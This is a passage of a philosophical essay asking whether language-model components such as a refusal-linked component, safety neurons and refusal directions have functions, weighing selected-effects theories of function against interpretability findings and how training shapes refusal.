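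Suppressing a component in a language model resembles silencing Nif with a drug. The later layers were trained with K always present, and now they have to work without it. Their weights stay fixed, so they can't readjust over several days as HVC did, even if some components partly compensate within a single run. Testing for a recovery like the birds' would require training the model further with K missing, on text that contains no refusals. If refusals came back, that would suggest that K's absence had mainly disrupted the later layers, but the researcher would also have to train an intact copy in the same way to see what the extra training did by itself.

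### Turning a component up

Researchers also strengthen components. *From Detection to Refusal* increased the output of the detection heads, safety neurons and refusal heads in six models. Under one kind of attack, the average share of safe replies rose from 43.2% to 69.7%, while accuracy on four ordinary benchmarks fell by only 1.7%.

Amplifying the safety neurons and refusal heads could be a useful safety measure, but it is limited evidence about their function. The researchers chose these components because their outputs pointed along the refusal direction, so amplifying those outputs should produce more refusals whatever the components normally do. They also counted a reply as safe if an automated classifier found nothing harmful in it, so a garbled reply could pass as easily as a refusal.

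Steering raises a similar problem. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that they could strongly influence refusals in each of 13 open chat models through one direction in the residual stream. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, such a result identifies a "control handle". A control handle may not detect harmful requests, just as the test button on a smoke alarm sets off the siren without detecting smoke. A steering vector might also mix several concepts, such as the harmfulness of a request and the decision to refuse it.

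To claim that the model has an internal variable for refusal, Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that the same vector works on new kinds of text, that its effects are specific, and ideally that it combines predictably with other interventions. Such evidence would make it less likely that the vector is merely a convenient way to control refusal, although the same variable might still have other effects that nobody has tested.

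### Three explanations of K

To find a component's causal role, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation it is supposed to perform and predicting what else should be true if it does. The predictions should cover where and when an effect will appear, what will change downstream, and what will stay the same. For example, K might affect refusals by detecting harm, by triggering apology phrases, or by keeping the model coherent on requests it would normally refuse.

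All three could produce the same four counts. Suppose the tester counts a reply as a refusal only if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry". If K triggers those phrases, the model might still decline when K is suppressed, but with a blunt "No" that she wouldn't count. If K keeps the model coherent, suppressing it might produce nonsense, which she also wouldn't count. Reading the replies is therefore a quick and informative first step. The table lists this prediction and several others.

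| Experiment | K detects harm | K triggers apology phrases | K keeps the model coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads a harmful passage in the middle of a long document | K is active | K is quiet, since no apology is due | K is active, and also on harmless passages about the same subjects |
| The model says that it can't help because it has no internet access | K is quiet | K is active | K is quiet |
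| Suppress K and read the replies to harmful requests | Fluent answers | Refusals without the usual apology | Garbled or irrelevant text |
| Suppress K and ask the model to label requests as harmful or harmless | More mistakes | Little change | Confused replies to requests on these subjects |
| Turn K up on a harmless request | The model refuses and calls the request dangerous | The model apologises, and may then answer | Little change, unless K is so strong that it disrupts the model |

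The labelling task is especially useful because the model can do it without refusing anything. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing parts of the chip would have been more informative if they could have made it repeat a single operation, and labelling is closer to a single operation than a whole conversation is. Labelling can also distinguish a component that detects harm from one that triggers refusals in general, which the replies alone can't do. Suppressing either might produce fluent answers, but only suppressing the detector should make the labels less accurate. Even if the labels stay accurate, K might still detect harm, because another component may supply the same information.

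If the replies are garbled, the researcher needs a further check, for the reason the finches illustrate. K might have nothing to do with coherence, and the garbling might come from the sudden loss of an input that later layers normally receive. She could patch in K's value from a similar but harmless request, which would give those layers a more familiar input than zero. She could also suppress other components that add equally large vectors on the same requests. This is a stricter comparison than suppressing random components, many of which may be adding almost nothing on those requests. If suppressing the others garbles the replies just as badly, the garbling is no reason to think that K has a particular role in coherence.

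The table leaves out the possibility, raised earlier, that K responds only to alarming words. If all the harmful requests contain such words and none of the harmless ones do, such a component will look like a detector of harm in most of the tests. To tell the two apart, the researcher has to include harmless requests that sound alarming and harmful requests in bland language.

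## Function as the reason a thing is there

Experiments might tell a researcher whether K detects harm, triggers apologies or keeps the model coherent, but they wouldn't tell her why the network contains K. Yet "K is for refusing harmful requests" can mean that K is there because it gets them refused. The philosopher Larry Wright built a definition on this meaning in 1973, two years before Cummins published his. For Wright, the function of X is Z if and only if:

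- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Hearts are there because they pump blood, and the pumping results from their being there, so pumping is their function. The sound of a heartbeat helps doctors, but that isn't why people have hearts. Wright wanted above all to separate functions from lucky benefits like this one. His definition is much shorter than earlier ones, partly because he expected less of an explanation, as Godfrey-Smith points out in *Functions* (1993). Philosophers had thought that a functional explanation of hearts must imply that hearts exist. But the body's need for a pump doesn't imply that, since another organ might have pumped the blood. For Wright, an explanation only has to rule out some of the alternatives.

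Wright's formula is too broad. In 1976 Christopher Boorse published a set of counterexamples, which Garson (2012) retells in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*. A hose in a laboratory leaks poisonous gas, and any scientist who tries to mend it passes out. The leak persists because it knocks out scientists, so by Wright's formula that is its function. The backwash a stick creates in a stream may keep it pinned against a rock. Obesity discourages exercise, which keeps people obese. All three contribute to their own persistence, but none seems to be for anything.

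*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) also objects to the way Wright uses "because". Wright allows that X may be there now because it does Z now, but doesn't explain how a thing's present effect could bring about its present existence. The biologist Francisco Ayala had suggested a way round this problem in 1970, which was to explain a present trait by its past effects. Honeybees have stingers today because stingers protected the colonies of earlier bees, and this helped bees with stingers to leave more descendants.

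### What selection favoured

*Selected-effects theory* defines a trait's function as the effect for which a selection process favoured it, making Ayala's idea part of the definition. Millikan and Neander reached this view independently in the early 1980s, and Neander defends it in *Functions as Selected Effects*.

Millikan's full definition is long, and Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, goes through it step by step. Leaving out some technicalities, a thing with a certain character C has the function F if:

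1. some of its ancestors did F,
2. having C helped them to do F, so that things with C did F more often than things without C, and
3. this link between C and F is part of the explanation of why the thing exists.

For a heart, C is a certain structure and F is pumping blood. Hearts with that structure pumped more often than hearts without it, so the genes for building them spread. "Ancestors" means anything a thing descends from by copying. One thing copies another in some respect if a difference in the original would have produced a matching difference in the copy. The marks on a photocopy pass this test. A child's left arm isn't a copy of a parent's, because a parent who has lost an arm doesn't have one-armed children, but copied genes build both the parent's arm and the child's.

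The leak and the stick have no functions on this definition because nothing copied them. The definition also requires selection. The Earth's position and velocity last year produced its position and velocity this year, so in this sense its orbit copies itself every year, but it wasn't selected over other orbits.

The definition also separates functions from side effects. Children inherit red hearts as reliably as they inherit pumping hearts, but only the pumping helped their ancestors survive. Philosophers say there was selection *of* red hearts but selection *for* pumping.

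A statement of function explains something about a population rather than about one animal. In Garson's example, the function of a zebra's stripes is to deter biting flies. This helps explain why striped zebras exist, but a particular zebra has stripes because of the genes it inherited and the way it grew. A trait can also have a function even if it is rare. About 1% of male ruffs, a kind of wading bird, look like females. Selection may keep this form rare, but its unusual features still have functions.

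### How a part can fail at its function

On Cummins's account, a heart that can't pump doesn't have the function of pumping. Selected-effects theory avoids this result because it defines a part's function by its history, not by what the part can do now. A deformed heart still has the function of pumping, since it comes from genes that spread because earlier hearts pumped.

A thing can even fail at its function most of the time. Millikan notes that most mating displays may attract no mate, although that is what they are for. She also doesn't think that a broken part gets its function from resembling working ones. A piece of driftwood isn't an oar however much it looks like one, and a can opener built on an entirely new principle is still a can opener even if it doesn't work.

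We can also use history to identify which circumstances are normal, a question that caused trouble when K failed on very long requests. Millikan gives the example of a mouse called Amos, who tends to escape from cats, but not under water or without oxygen, so any statement of what he can do assumes normal conditions. She concludes that these are roughly the conditions in which escaping actually helped earlier mice to survive. They can't be the average conditions for mice, because throwing every mouse except Amos into outer space would put the average mouse in a vacuum without changing what is normal for Amos. They can't be the best conditions for mice either, since those would include a world without cats.

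### How recent the selection has to be

Many biologists think feathers first spread because they kept animals warm, and only later helped them to fly. Bones may have begun as stores of phosphate. If a part's function were whatever it was first selected for, the function of bones would be to store phosphate, not to support the body.

Godfrey-Smith therefore counts as functions only the effects that led recent selection to maintain a trait. This also fits biologists' distinction between functional explanations and evolutionary explanations of how a trait first became established.

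Requiring recent selection also deals with vestigial organs. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, describe the human appendix as a former home for bacteria that broke down cellulose. Selection favoured it for that in our distant ancestors, so a theory with no time limit implies that housing those bacteria is still its function. Griffiths, in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, avoids this by defining the recent past as a period long enough for a useless trait to have degenerated noticeably at the usual rate of mutation.

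But a trait can be useful without recent selection for its usefulness, as Schwartz (1999) argues in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*. Selection needs inherited differences that affect survival or reproduction, and development may protect an important organ so well from mutations that hardly any appear. Selection may also preserve a trait for some other reason. For example, birds with feathers poor for flying might die of cold before they try to fly. Likewise, when biologists removed the gene Syk from mice to study its role in immune cells, most of the mice died before or soon after birth, apparently because the gene also matters for blood vessels. So selection may be maintaining Syk for its role in blood vessels rather than in the immune system.

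Schwartz concludes that if functions required recent selection, biologists could hardly ever be confident that hearts are for pumping. He proposes instead that for a trait to have the function F, selection must have favoured it for doing F at some time, and doing F must recently have helped its owners survive and reproduce. This rule looks better because biologists can often find separate evidence for each condition. A feather's intricate structure is evidence of past selection for flight, and watching birds is enough to show that flight is still useful.

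### Selection without copying

Neurons don't have offspring, and neither do the components of a network during a single training run. If functions require copying, neither can acquire one directly. Garson thinks the requirement is arbitrary. On his generalised theory, a trait's function is something it does that has led it either to reproduce more than its rivals in a population or to outlast them. Garson calls outlasting rivals *differential retention*, and it requires no copying.

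Garson's main example is an octopus with a neuron that responds to crabs. The neuron has two connections of equal strength, one leading to attack and the other to retreat. The octopus attacks a crab, the crab hurts it, and the pain weakens the first connection. From then on, the octopus retreats. Garson says that the second connection has the function of causing retreat from crabs, because that is why it prevailed over the first. Defining its function this way explains why the connection is there and leaves room for it to malfunction later. Since these were the reasons for accepting selected-effects theory, he sees no good reason to insist that functions also require copying. Whether adjusting a network's weights counts as selection of any kind is a separate question.

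In the standard objection, hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they resist erosion. But nobody thinks a rock's hardness is *for* resisting erosion, or that a rock has malfunctioned if it erodes anyway.

Garson first answered that the rocks aren't a population, since the members of a population must affect one another's chances of lasting. Critics, including Neander, responded with imagined rocks that do affect one another. Garson then required each member to affect many of the others, and critics imagined the rocks in a tumbling machine. He now requires the members to be of the same type and to affect one another through their use of shared resources, as animals do when they drink from the same pool. A member may hinder or help the others' use of the resource.

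| Rocks | Do they affect one another's survival? | Does each affect many others? | Do they use a common resource? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered on a beach | No | No | No |
| Piled up and knocked together by waves | Yes | No, only its neighbours | No |
| Shaken in a tumbling machine | Yes | Yes | No |

The last requirement excludes the rocks, but it may also exclude the octopus. Connections in a real brain may compete for something they all need, but in Garson's story pain weakens one of them without any competition.

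Roloff criticised earlier versions of the theory for failing to say where a population ends. A neuron survives only as long as its octopus does, and octopuses compete for food, so the neurons of rival octopuses affect one another's survival. If they all belong to one population, many neurons that did something quite different will have lasted just as long, so "it caused retreat" no longer explains well why this connection survived. Garson's new wording doesn't clearly solve this, because the rival neurons are of the same type and depend on the same food.

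Roloff also argues that retention explains less than reproduction does. Retention can't spread a trait, since without copying the population can only shrink. And when a connection survives, nearly all of its properties survive with it, so retention explains why the connection still exists but not why it has one trait rather than another. Roloff accepts that functions gained through retention may explain something, but regards them as marginal cases at best. He would rather derive the connection's function from the function of the mechanism that strengthened it. The brain evolved this mechanism to strengthen connections that lead to successful behaviour.

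In Garson's defence, requiring copying doesn't rule out every strange case. Some clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection as they grow and split. One philosopher imagined a machine that happens to duplicate smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones, because the smooth ones fall more easily into gaps. Smoothness would spread without having a function.

### A creature with no past, and a trait with no past

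A *swampman* is an exact double of a person, formed by chance from scattered molecules. The name comes from a story by Donald Davidson in which lightning turns a dead tree in a swamp into his replica. A swampman's heart pumps just as the person's does. But the swampman has no ancestors, so on any selected-effects theory its heart has no function, and stopping wouldn't be a malfunction.

Many people find this absurd. Millikan accepts it, and compares the double's heart to fool's gold. She is offering a theoretical definition, like "water is H₂O", which may take precedence over what competent speakers would say about an imaginary case. She adds that nothing so complex and well organised has ever turned up in the real world without the right kind of history. Neander is less willing to set ordinary concepts aside, and argues that analysing them is important to the philosophy of science.

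New traits raise a similar problem in real animals. If a mutation gives one animal a useful new structure, selection hasn't yet favoured it, so on this theory it has no function, however much it helps. The same structure may have a function in the animal's descendants. *Biological functions are causes, not effects* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2023) lists this among the familiar objections to the theory. Its defenders can answer that the structure was a lucky benefit in the first animal, and that Wright wanted to distinguish such benefits from functions.

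Co-option is easier to handle, because a part can gain a function it didn't begin with. When feathers that had evolved for warmth first helped an animal to glide, gliding was only a lucky benefit. Flight became a function of feathers once selection favoured them for it. Likewise, ostriches inherited their wings from flying ancestors but now use them for balance and display.

The verdicts differ as follows.

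| Case | Selected at any time | Selected recently | Selected once and still useful | Contributes now (Cummins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swampman's heart: pumping | Not a function | Not a function | Not a function | Function |
| Human appendix: housing bacteria that digest cellulose | Function | Not a function | Not a function | Not a function |
| Useful mutation in the first animal to have it | Not a function | Not a function | Not a function | Function |
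| A flying bird's feathers: flight | Function | Function, if recent selection was for flight | Function | Function |

Sterelny and Griffiths describe reading as useful but not an adaptation, since our brains didn't evolve for it. But one area of the brain helps people recognise written words. Garson argues that if learning kept some connections there over others because they helped with reading, then helping with reading is their function, even though nothing in our ancestors' brains had that function.

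### Does selection leave out what the part does?

García-Valdecasas and Deacon add four objections of their own. The first two concern "bare" versions of the theory, on which a trait has a function simply because it is a copy of earlier traits with the same effects. Such a theory doesn't distinguish functions from incidental effects, or useful traits from neutral and harmful ones. It would make the heart's colour as functional as its pumping, and would make wisdom teeth functional even in the roughly 25% of people whose wisdom teeth can come through crooked or get stuck in the jaw. These are good objections to bare versions, but a theory that requires selection *for* an effect excludes the heart's colour, and one that requires recent selection or recent usefulness can exclude those wisdom teeth.

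García-Valdecasas and Deacon intend their third objection to apply to every version of selected-effects theory. Natural selection does no physical work and, like a sieve, only lets some traits through and not others. Hearts do work, and so do the bodies that grow them and produce the surplus offspring from which selection draws. García-Valdecasas and Deacon conclude that the theory assumes the activity it ought to explain. Their fourth objection is that this leads to a regress, because the function of today's hearts depends on that of earlier hearts, and so on endlessly.

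The regress objection isn't convincing. Earlier hearts had to pump, but pumping didn't have to be their function already. It could have been just a lucky benefit when selection first favoured it. A history of selection doesn't explain how a heart pumps, which is the third objection, but the theory was meant to explain why there are hearts. Neander accepts that selected functions have no causal power of the relevant kind, but argues that they can still help physiologists explain how bodies work.

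García-Valdecasas and Deacon prefer to define function by the work an organism does, moment by moment, to keep itself from running down. For example, one can measure the work of keeping a mammal warm against the heat it loses through its skin. They acknowledge that their definition has much in common with Cummins's account. Their definition wouldn't help much with K, because a language model does no such work to maintain itself.

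### Two meanings of one word

Many philosophers now think that biologists use "function" in at least two legitimate ways. For example, some brain cells have a fatty coating, called myelin, that lets them carry signals efficiently over long distances. Godfrey-Smith points out that a biologist who says this is myelin's function could be answering either of two different questions, why the coating is there or how the brain performs some complicated task, though the answer to both may be the same.

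The philosopher Philip Kitcher hoped to unite the two meanings of function through the idea of design, which can come from natural selection or human intention. Godfrey-Smith objects with a case about fruit flies. Heat makes flies develop faster and end up smaller, and small flies dry out more easily. In one Middle Eastern population, the hot places are humid and the dry places are cooler, so the flies grow larger where they are most at risk of drying out. Around Puerto Rico the hot places are dry, so the same chemistry makes flies smaller where they need to be larger. As Godfrey-Smith reads him, Kitcher would have to say that the chemistry of the Middle Eastern flies has the function of adjusting their size to their surroundings. But the chemistry is an unavoidable part of how these flies develop, and it is useful in that region only by luck. Cummins can call this adjustment a function without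 suggesting that it explains why the chemistry is there.

Garson, following Neander, calls the two meanings *proper* and *minimal* function. A part can fail at its proper function. A minimal function is just an activity that a part's structure makes possible, such as the kneecap's part in straightening the leg. A crushed kneecap can no longer help straighten the leg, but in the minimal sense it has only changed, not malfunctioned. This distinction differs slightly from the one between Wright and Cummins. Godfrey-Smith thinks Cummins's account also allows malfunction, when one part can't do what others of its kind do.

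A dispute in genetics shows what can happen when people mix the two meanings. In September 2012 the ENCODE project, a large collaboration to catalogue the working parts of human DNA, reported that it could assign biochemical functions to about 80% of the genome. A stretch of DNA counted if, in at least one type of cell, it produced RNA, bound certain proteins or showed other signs of biochemical activity. Many news reports said this overturned the idea of "junk DNA", which holds that much of the genome does nothing for the organism. But that idea is about proper function, and ENCODE had measured something much closer to minimal function.

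Critics soon objected. Comparisons between species suggested that selection was preserving about a tenth of the genome or less. The biologist Dan Graur and his colleagues pointed out that if both this figure and ENCODE's were accepted as measures of function, some 70% of the genome would be functional, yet no mutation there could do any harm. W. Ford Doolittle, whom Garson cites on the confusion, asked what ENCODE's methods would find in a lungfish, since some lungfish have about forty times as much DNA as people. If most of that DNA were active too, either a lungfish would need vastly more functional DNA than a person does, or activity would be a poor guide to what DNA is for.

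In 2014 members of the project replied that biochemical, evolutionary and genetic evidence give different estimates, and that researchers should combine them. This was reasonable, because comparisons between species can miss functions that evolved recently. Their map of activity was also useful, whether or not that activity is called function. But the 80% figure couldn't show how much of the genome is there because of what it does. Similarly, a count of "safety neurons" based on activity can't show how many neurons are there because they make a model safe.

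## Whether training gives components functions

A neuron can be in a network because it makes the model safe only if something put it there, or kept it there, for that effect. For most components the obvious candidate is training. The argument that training gives them functions runs as follows:

1. If something keeps a part because of one of its effects, then that effect is the part's function.
2. Training keeps or strengthens the parts of a network because of their effect on the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones.
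3. So the parts of a trained network have functions.

The first premise is selected-effects theory in a form like Garson's, which doesn't require copying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers who explain mental content by functions usually accept that those functions come from natural selection or "some other similar process". The harder question is whether training is similar enough to natural selection.

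### One step of training

Take a network with only two weights, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The inputs are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.1, the desired output is 1, and both weights start at 0. The loss is half the squared error:

L = ½(1 − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂)²

At the start the output is 0 and the loss is 0.5. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how fast the loss would fall if each weight rose. This rate is the error times the weight's input, so it is 1 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. Gradient descent multiplies these rates by a step size, here 0.5, and adds the results to the weights. The weights become 0.5 and 0.05, the output rises to 0.505, and the loss falls to about 0.12.

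In this step, the algorithm ran the network once, with both weights at 0, and calculated how changing each weight would affect the loss. Testing alternative weights would have given much the same result. Raising the first weight by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.01, and raising the second by 0.01 lowers it by about 0.001, which is the same ratio of ten to one. The calculation therefore provides roughly the information a breeder would get by comparing many slightly different networks.

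Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, hold that the function of an arrangement of weights depends on its role in lowering the loss. They acknowledge that mutations are random whereas gradient descent moves weights towards lower loss, but they don't think this matters, because both processes create a clear sense of a goal. They are right that the difference in randomness doesn't matter, since a breeder who could choose which mutations occurred would still be selecting if she then kept only some of the animals. But optimisation alone isn't enough to give something a function. A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl also moves towards lower potential energy, but its resting place has no function.

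The missing trials are a more serious difference. Ayala solved Wright's problem by explaining a present trait by its past effects. The first weight had no past effects, since at 0 it contributed nothing to the output. It rose to 0.5 because of the effect a larger weight *would* have, though no larger weight had been tried. This looks more like an engineer's calculation than an ancestor's success.

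Later training steps fit the theory better. If the algorithm keeps repeating the example, the weights settle at about 0.99 and 0.099, where the loss is zero. If something then disturbs the first weight, the loss rises and the next steps correct the output. By this stage the weight already contributes, and it stays near its value because that contribution keeps the loss low. This is at least close to the recent selection that Godfrey-Smith requires for a function. The second premise is therefore more plausible as a claim about how training maintains parts than about how it first produces them.

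Even so, a part can last through training without being useful. If x₂ were 0 in every later example, the second weight would have no effect on the loss, so gradient descent would keep it at 0.099 indefinitely. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A weight then keeps its size only if gradient updates counteract the shrinkage, so a useless part fades much as a useless organ does. Survival is therefore better evidence of a function in a network trained with weight decay.

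### Where there are real rivals

Reinforcement learning does try alternatives. In one common method, the model writes several replies to the same request, a scoring system grades them, and the algorithm makes the replies that score above the group's average more probable. Suppose the model writes eight replies to a request for a poison recipe, and the two refusals score 1 while the six answers score 0. The average is 0.25, so the algorithm multiplies its adjustments by +0.75 for each refusal and −0.25 for each answer. If K helped to produce the refusals, training strengthened K partly because of something K had already done. This is close to Garson's octopus example, in which pain weakened the connection that had led to an attack.

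But here the competition is between replies, not components. Once the replies are scored, the algorithm changes each weight according to how the change would affect their probability. A component that did not help cause the two refusals can still grow if a stronger version of it would have made them more likely. So although training actually tries out the replies, it still assigns credit to K by calculation.

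Developers also save copies of a network at intervals, called checkpoints. They may test several and release only one, which is then copied to many computers. This is selection in a plain sense, with rivals, winners and even copying. If one checkpoint won because it refused more harmful requests, and it did so because its K was stronger, then K's effect helps explain why the released copies contain a strong K. (The developers' intentions may give K a function in another way as well.)

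Roloff's complaint about retention also applies here, because choosing a checkpoint keeps all its components, useful or not. If K was the same in every checkpoint, choosing among them gave K no function. Selection among whole models can give a function only to components that differed between candidates and affected which one was chosen.

### Populations, credit and boundaries

A single training run involves only one network, which isn't a population. Someone who accepts Garson's theory could reply that the population consists of the weights. In the two-weight example, the weights compete for a shared resource, as Garson's latest version requires. The second weight would have had to reach 10 to produce the desired output on its own, but it stopped at 0.099 because the first had already removed nearly all the error. However, Garson's theory is about parts that outlast their rivals, and neither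 weight disappeared. The comparison is closer with weight decay, since a weight can shrink almost to zero when other weights make its contribution unnecessary.

Alternatively, one could drop the requirement. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea. For Shea, an outcome of a behaviour counts as a success if earlier outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the tendency to behave that way, whether in an organism, a lineage or some other system. A language model's training is the natural place to look for such a history.

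This approach suits networks better. Selected-effects theorists wanted a population because it provides a comparison. Gradient descent also compares the present weights with slightly different ones, though those alternatives never exist. It's hard to see why they must exist if the calculation accurately predicts what they would have done. A philosopher who insists on actual competitors will still say that ordinary training gives components no functions.

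Credit for a fall in the loss can be divided among components. This answers another objection, that the credit is spread across billions of weights and so no particular component gets any. For a small step, the fall in the loss is approximately the step size times the sum of the squared rates. In the example the squares are 1 and 0.01, so 99% of the credit goes to the first weight. The formula predicts a fall of 0.505, while the actual fall was about 0.38, because a step size of 0.5 is large. Real training steps are usually much smaller. K's share of the credit for a step is the sum of the shares of its weights.

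One objection is that analysts, not training, decide where one component ends and another begins. The same sum gives a share of the credit to any set of weights, even one made up of every thousandth weight in the network, which nobody thinks has a function. If K is also just a set that somebody chose, its share of the credit doesn't show that it has a function either.

A neuron is a unit in training because all the weights that feed into it affect the output through a single number, the neuron's activation. The gradient for each weight is the effect of that activation on the loss, multiplied by the weight's own input and by how strongly the activation responds to changes in the neuron's total input. Training therefore adjusts these weights together, according to what the neuron as a whole does. The gradients for an arbitrary list of weights have no such common factor. Attention heads are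 units in a looser sense, because the architecture gives each head its own weights but its output is a list of numbers instead of a single number.

Treating a refusal direction as a unit is harder to justify, because no weights belong to it alone and researchers have to construct it. Still, the direction may depend on training as well as on how researchers measured it. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) found that training on the opening words of refusals partly explains where the refusal direction lies in a small OLMo model.

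### Two networks with the same weights

Imagine two networks with identical weights. Developers trained one in the usual way, and someone typed in the other's weights by hand. Both networks refuse the same requests, and any experiment on component K has the same result in both. Whether K has the same function in both depends on where the typist got the weights.

If she copied the weights from the trained network, the second K passes Millikan's test for a copy and inherits whatever function the original had. This is the usual case, since the model that answers a user is almost always a copy of a file. If she worked out the weights herself so that K would trigger refusals, K has a designer instead of a training history. If she typed at random and happened to match the trained network, K is like the swampman's heart.

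Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) discuss the lucky case in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Their "Swamp LLM" is an untrained model that happens to start with exactly the weights of a trained one. They conclude that its internal states have no functions, and that there is no principled way to count some of its outputs as successes and others as failures. They add that even a short period of further training would begin to give those states functions.

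They also imagine a model that receives only pretraining but happens to end up with the same weights as a fully trained one. On their view, it has whatever functions pretraining can give, but none that come from the later stages. So if K normally gets its strength from refusal training, triggering refusals isn't K's function in this model, even though K triggers them just as reliably.

Someone who only wants to predict whether the model will refuse doesn't need to know whether training gave K a function. K's training history may still be useful evidence, because K probably works in conditions like those in which training shaped it. But the lucky K works in exactly the same conditions as the trained one. No test of the finished network can distinguish them, so no such test, including the one that produced the four counts, can by itself establish an etiological function.

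### What training selects for

Most philosophers who apply selected-effects theory to language models want to know whether the models' activations represent the world. On *teleosemantic* theories, a state represents something partly because it has the function of carrying information about that thing. These philosophers therefore have to say whether training selects and what it selects for.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's immediate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions that it may serve by doing so. They argue that training a model on people's preferences for accurate replies favours internal states that track the facts. They think the same holds for preferences for harmless replies, because avoiding harm requires sensitivity to a reply's possible effects in the world.

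The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether a model's states are about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that it doesn't matter how much a procedure contributes to performance, because even a small amount of training can introduce a new standard of success. Their reply matters for refusal, which developers usually teach in a short training stage after a very long one.

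Coelho Mollo and Millière make a more cautious case that pretraining can give components functions, using Othello-GPT. Researchers trained this network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and it developed directions in its activations that tracked the state of each square. When the researchers edited these activations, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. Coelho Mollo and Millière infer that the directions have the function of tracking the board, because they arose by helping the network predict legal moves. They expect this to happen in only some domains, since most text doesn't follow strict rules.

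Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, grants that gradient descent selects, but asks "selection against what?" A frog whose detector misses flies goes hungry, so the detector is tested against the world. A language model's training tests whether its text is suitable. The people who rate its replies know the world, but the model receives only their judgments of its text. In Cojocariu's view, the model's connection to the world derives from the raters'.

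A component whose function depends on its history can keep that function in a place where performing it does no good. A frog in a laboratory will snap at pellets, and we don't conclude that its detector was never for catching flies. Cojocariu imagines settlers taking a model trained on Earth to Mars, where it still recommends stepping outside for fresh air, and uses the example to argue that the model's states follow text about a world instead of the world. The advice would be dangerous, but it doesn't show that the states never had the function of following the world.

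Two other works also treat what is selected as closer to text. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, analyses an algorithm that turns words into lists of numbers, and concludes that these lists describe the contexts in which the words appear. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that current models have serious and neglected difficulty meeting the selection-history requirement. It holds that a pretrained model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects these states towards human beliefs as they appear in texts and annotations.

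K can have a function without representing anything, as a heart does, but Cojocariu's question still applies to it. An effect can explain why training strengthened K only if it changed the loss or the reward, and developers ordinarily calculate both from text. No gradient depended on whether a would-be poisoner later found a recipe elsewhere. If training gave K a function, the safest description of that function is making certain replies more likely after certain requests. Anyone who describes it as preventing harm has to show that the examples and scores were sensitive to harm, and how closely.

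### Where refusal came from

To say that refusal training gave K its function, we also have to know what K did before that training. Some models refuse harmful requests even before fine-tuning, although many researchers once assumed that models learn to refuse entirely in fine-tuning. In 2024, a group of interpretability researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three *base models*, which have had only pretraining. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the chat models made from them refused 90%.

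In two of the three models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the refusal direction from the chat model also controlled refusals in the base model. Fine-tuning seemed to have strengthened something that was already there. But both models were pretrained after ChatGPT's release, so their training text may have included its refusals. If so, pretraining was already a kind of refusal training, and ChatGPT's refusals would have shaped these models through the text, without any component being copied from ChatGPT.

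The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, learned from text that predates ChatGPT. It also refused about half the requests, but its refusals were often blunt, or replies that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Its chat version gave long, moralising refusals. The directions also transferred less well between the two versions, which suggests that fine-tuning changed more in this model. The researchers couldn't rule out the simpler explanation that LLaMA 1 was less capable.

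In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with fine-tuned ones from several families. They measured a refusal direction and, for contrast, a truthfulness direction, which tracks whether a model treats a statement as true. The refusal direction was quite different after fine-tuning, but the truthfulness direction was very similar, and they could use the base model's version of it to steer the fine-tuned model.

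Du and colleagues also tested how well refusal directions transfer between models by adding them to activations on harmless requests. The finished chat version of Llama 3.1 8B refused all the requests when its own direction was added, but only 8% when the base model's direction was added. Another model, made from the same base by supervised fine-tuning alone, refused 85% with the base direction. The transfer from base to fine-tuned models, which Du and colleagues describe as limited, evidently depends on the fine-tuning. The two fine-tuned models came from different training programmes, so the figures don't show at which stage the base direction became less effective.

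The refusal direction found in a chat model also works in its base model, as the 2024 experiments had shown, but the base model's direction often doesn't work in the chat model. One explanation is that the base model's later layers can already turn a suitable signal into a refusal, and fine-tuning supplies a new signal. Another is that the base model's direction may be a poor measurement of refusal, because base models refuse for mixed reasons, including incompetence.

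Checkpoints from throughout training can show more than a comparison of the model before and after. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released such checkpoints. It compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The refusal directions in the base and finished models had a cosine of only 0.155. That is still about twice what a comparison with suitably matched random directions would usually give, so the base model contained a weak precursor of the finished model's refusal direction.

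Over 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, the precursor settled into a stable form, but its cosine with the final refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, so it was not gradually turning into that direction. Directions for moral content were nearly in their final pretraining form by the end of that stage, and fine-tuning rotated them once, by about 40 degrees. A rotation of that size would leave a cosine of about 0.76, so it can't account for the much larger change in the refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the refusal direction is largely a product of the later training.

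That is good evidence about OLMo-3, but the finding may not hold for other model families, and the study traced only OLMo-3's history. In Llama 3.1, refusals draw on much broader moral content than in OLMo-3, so they may have a different origin.

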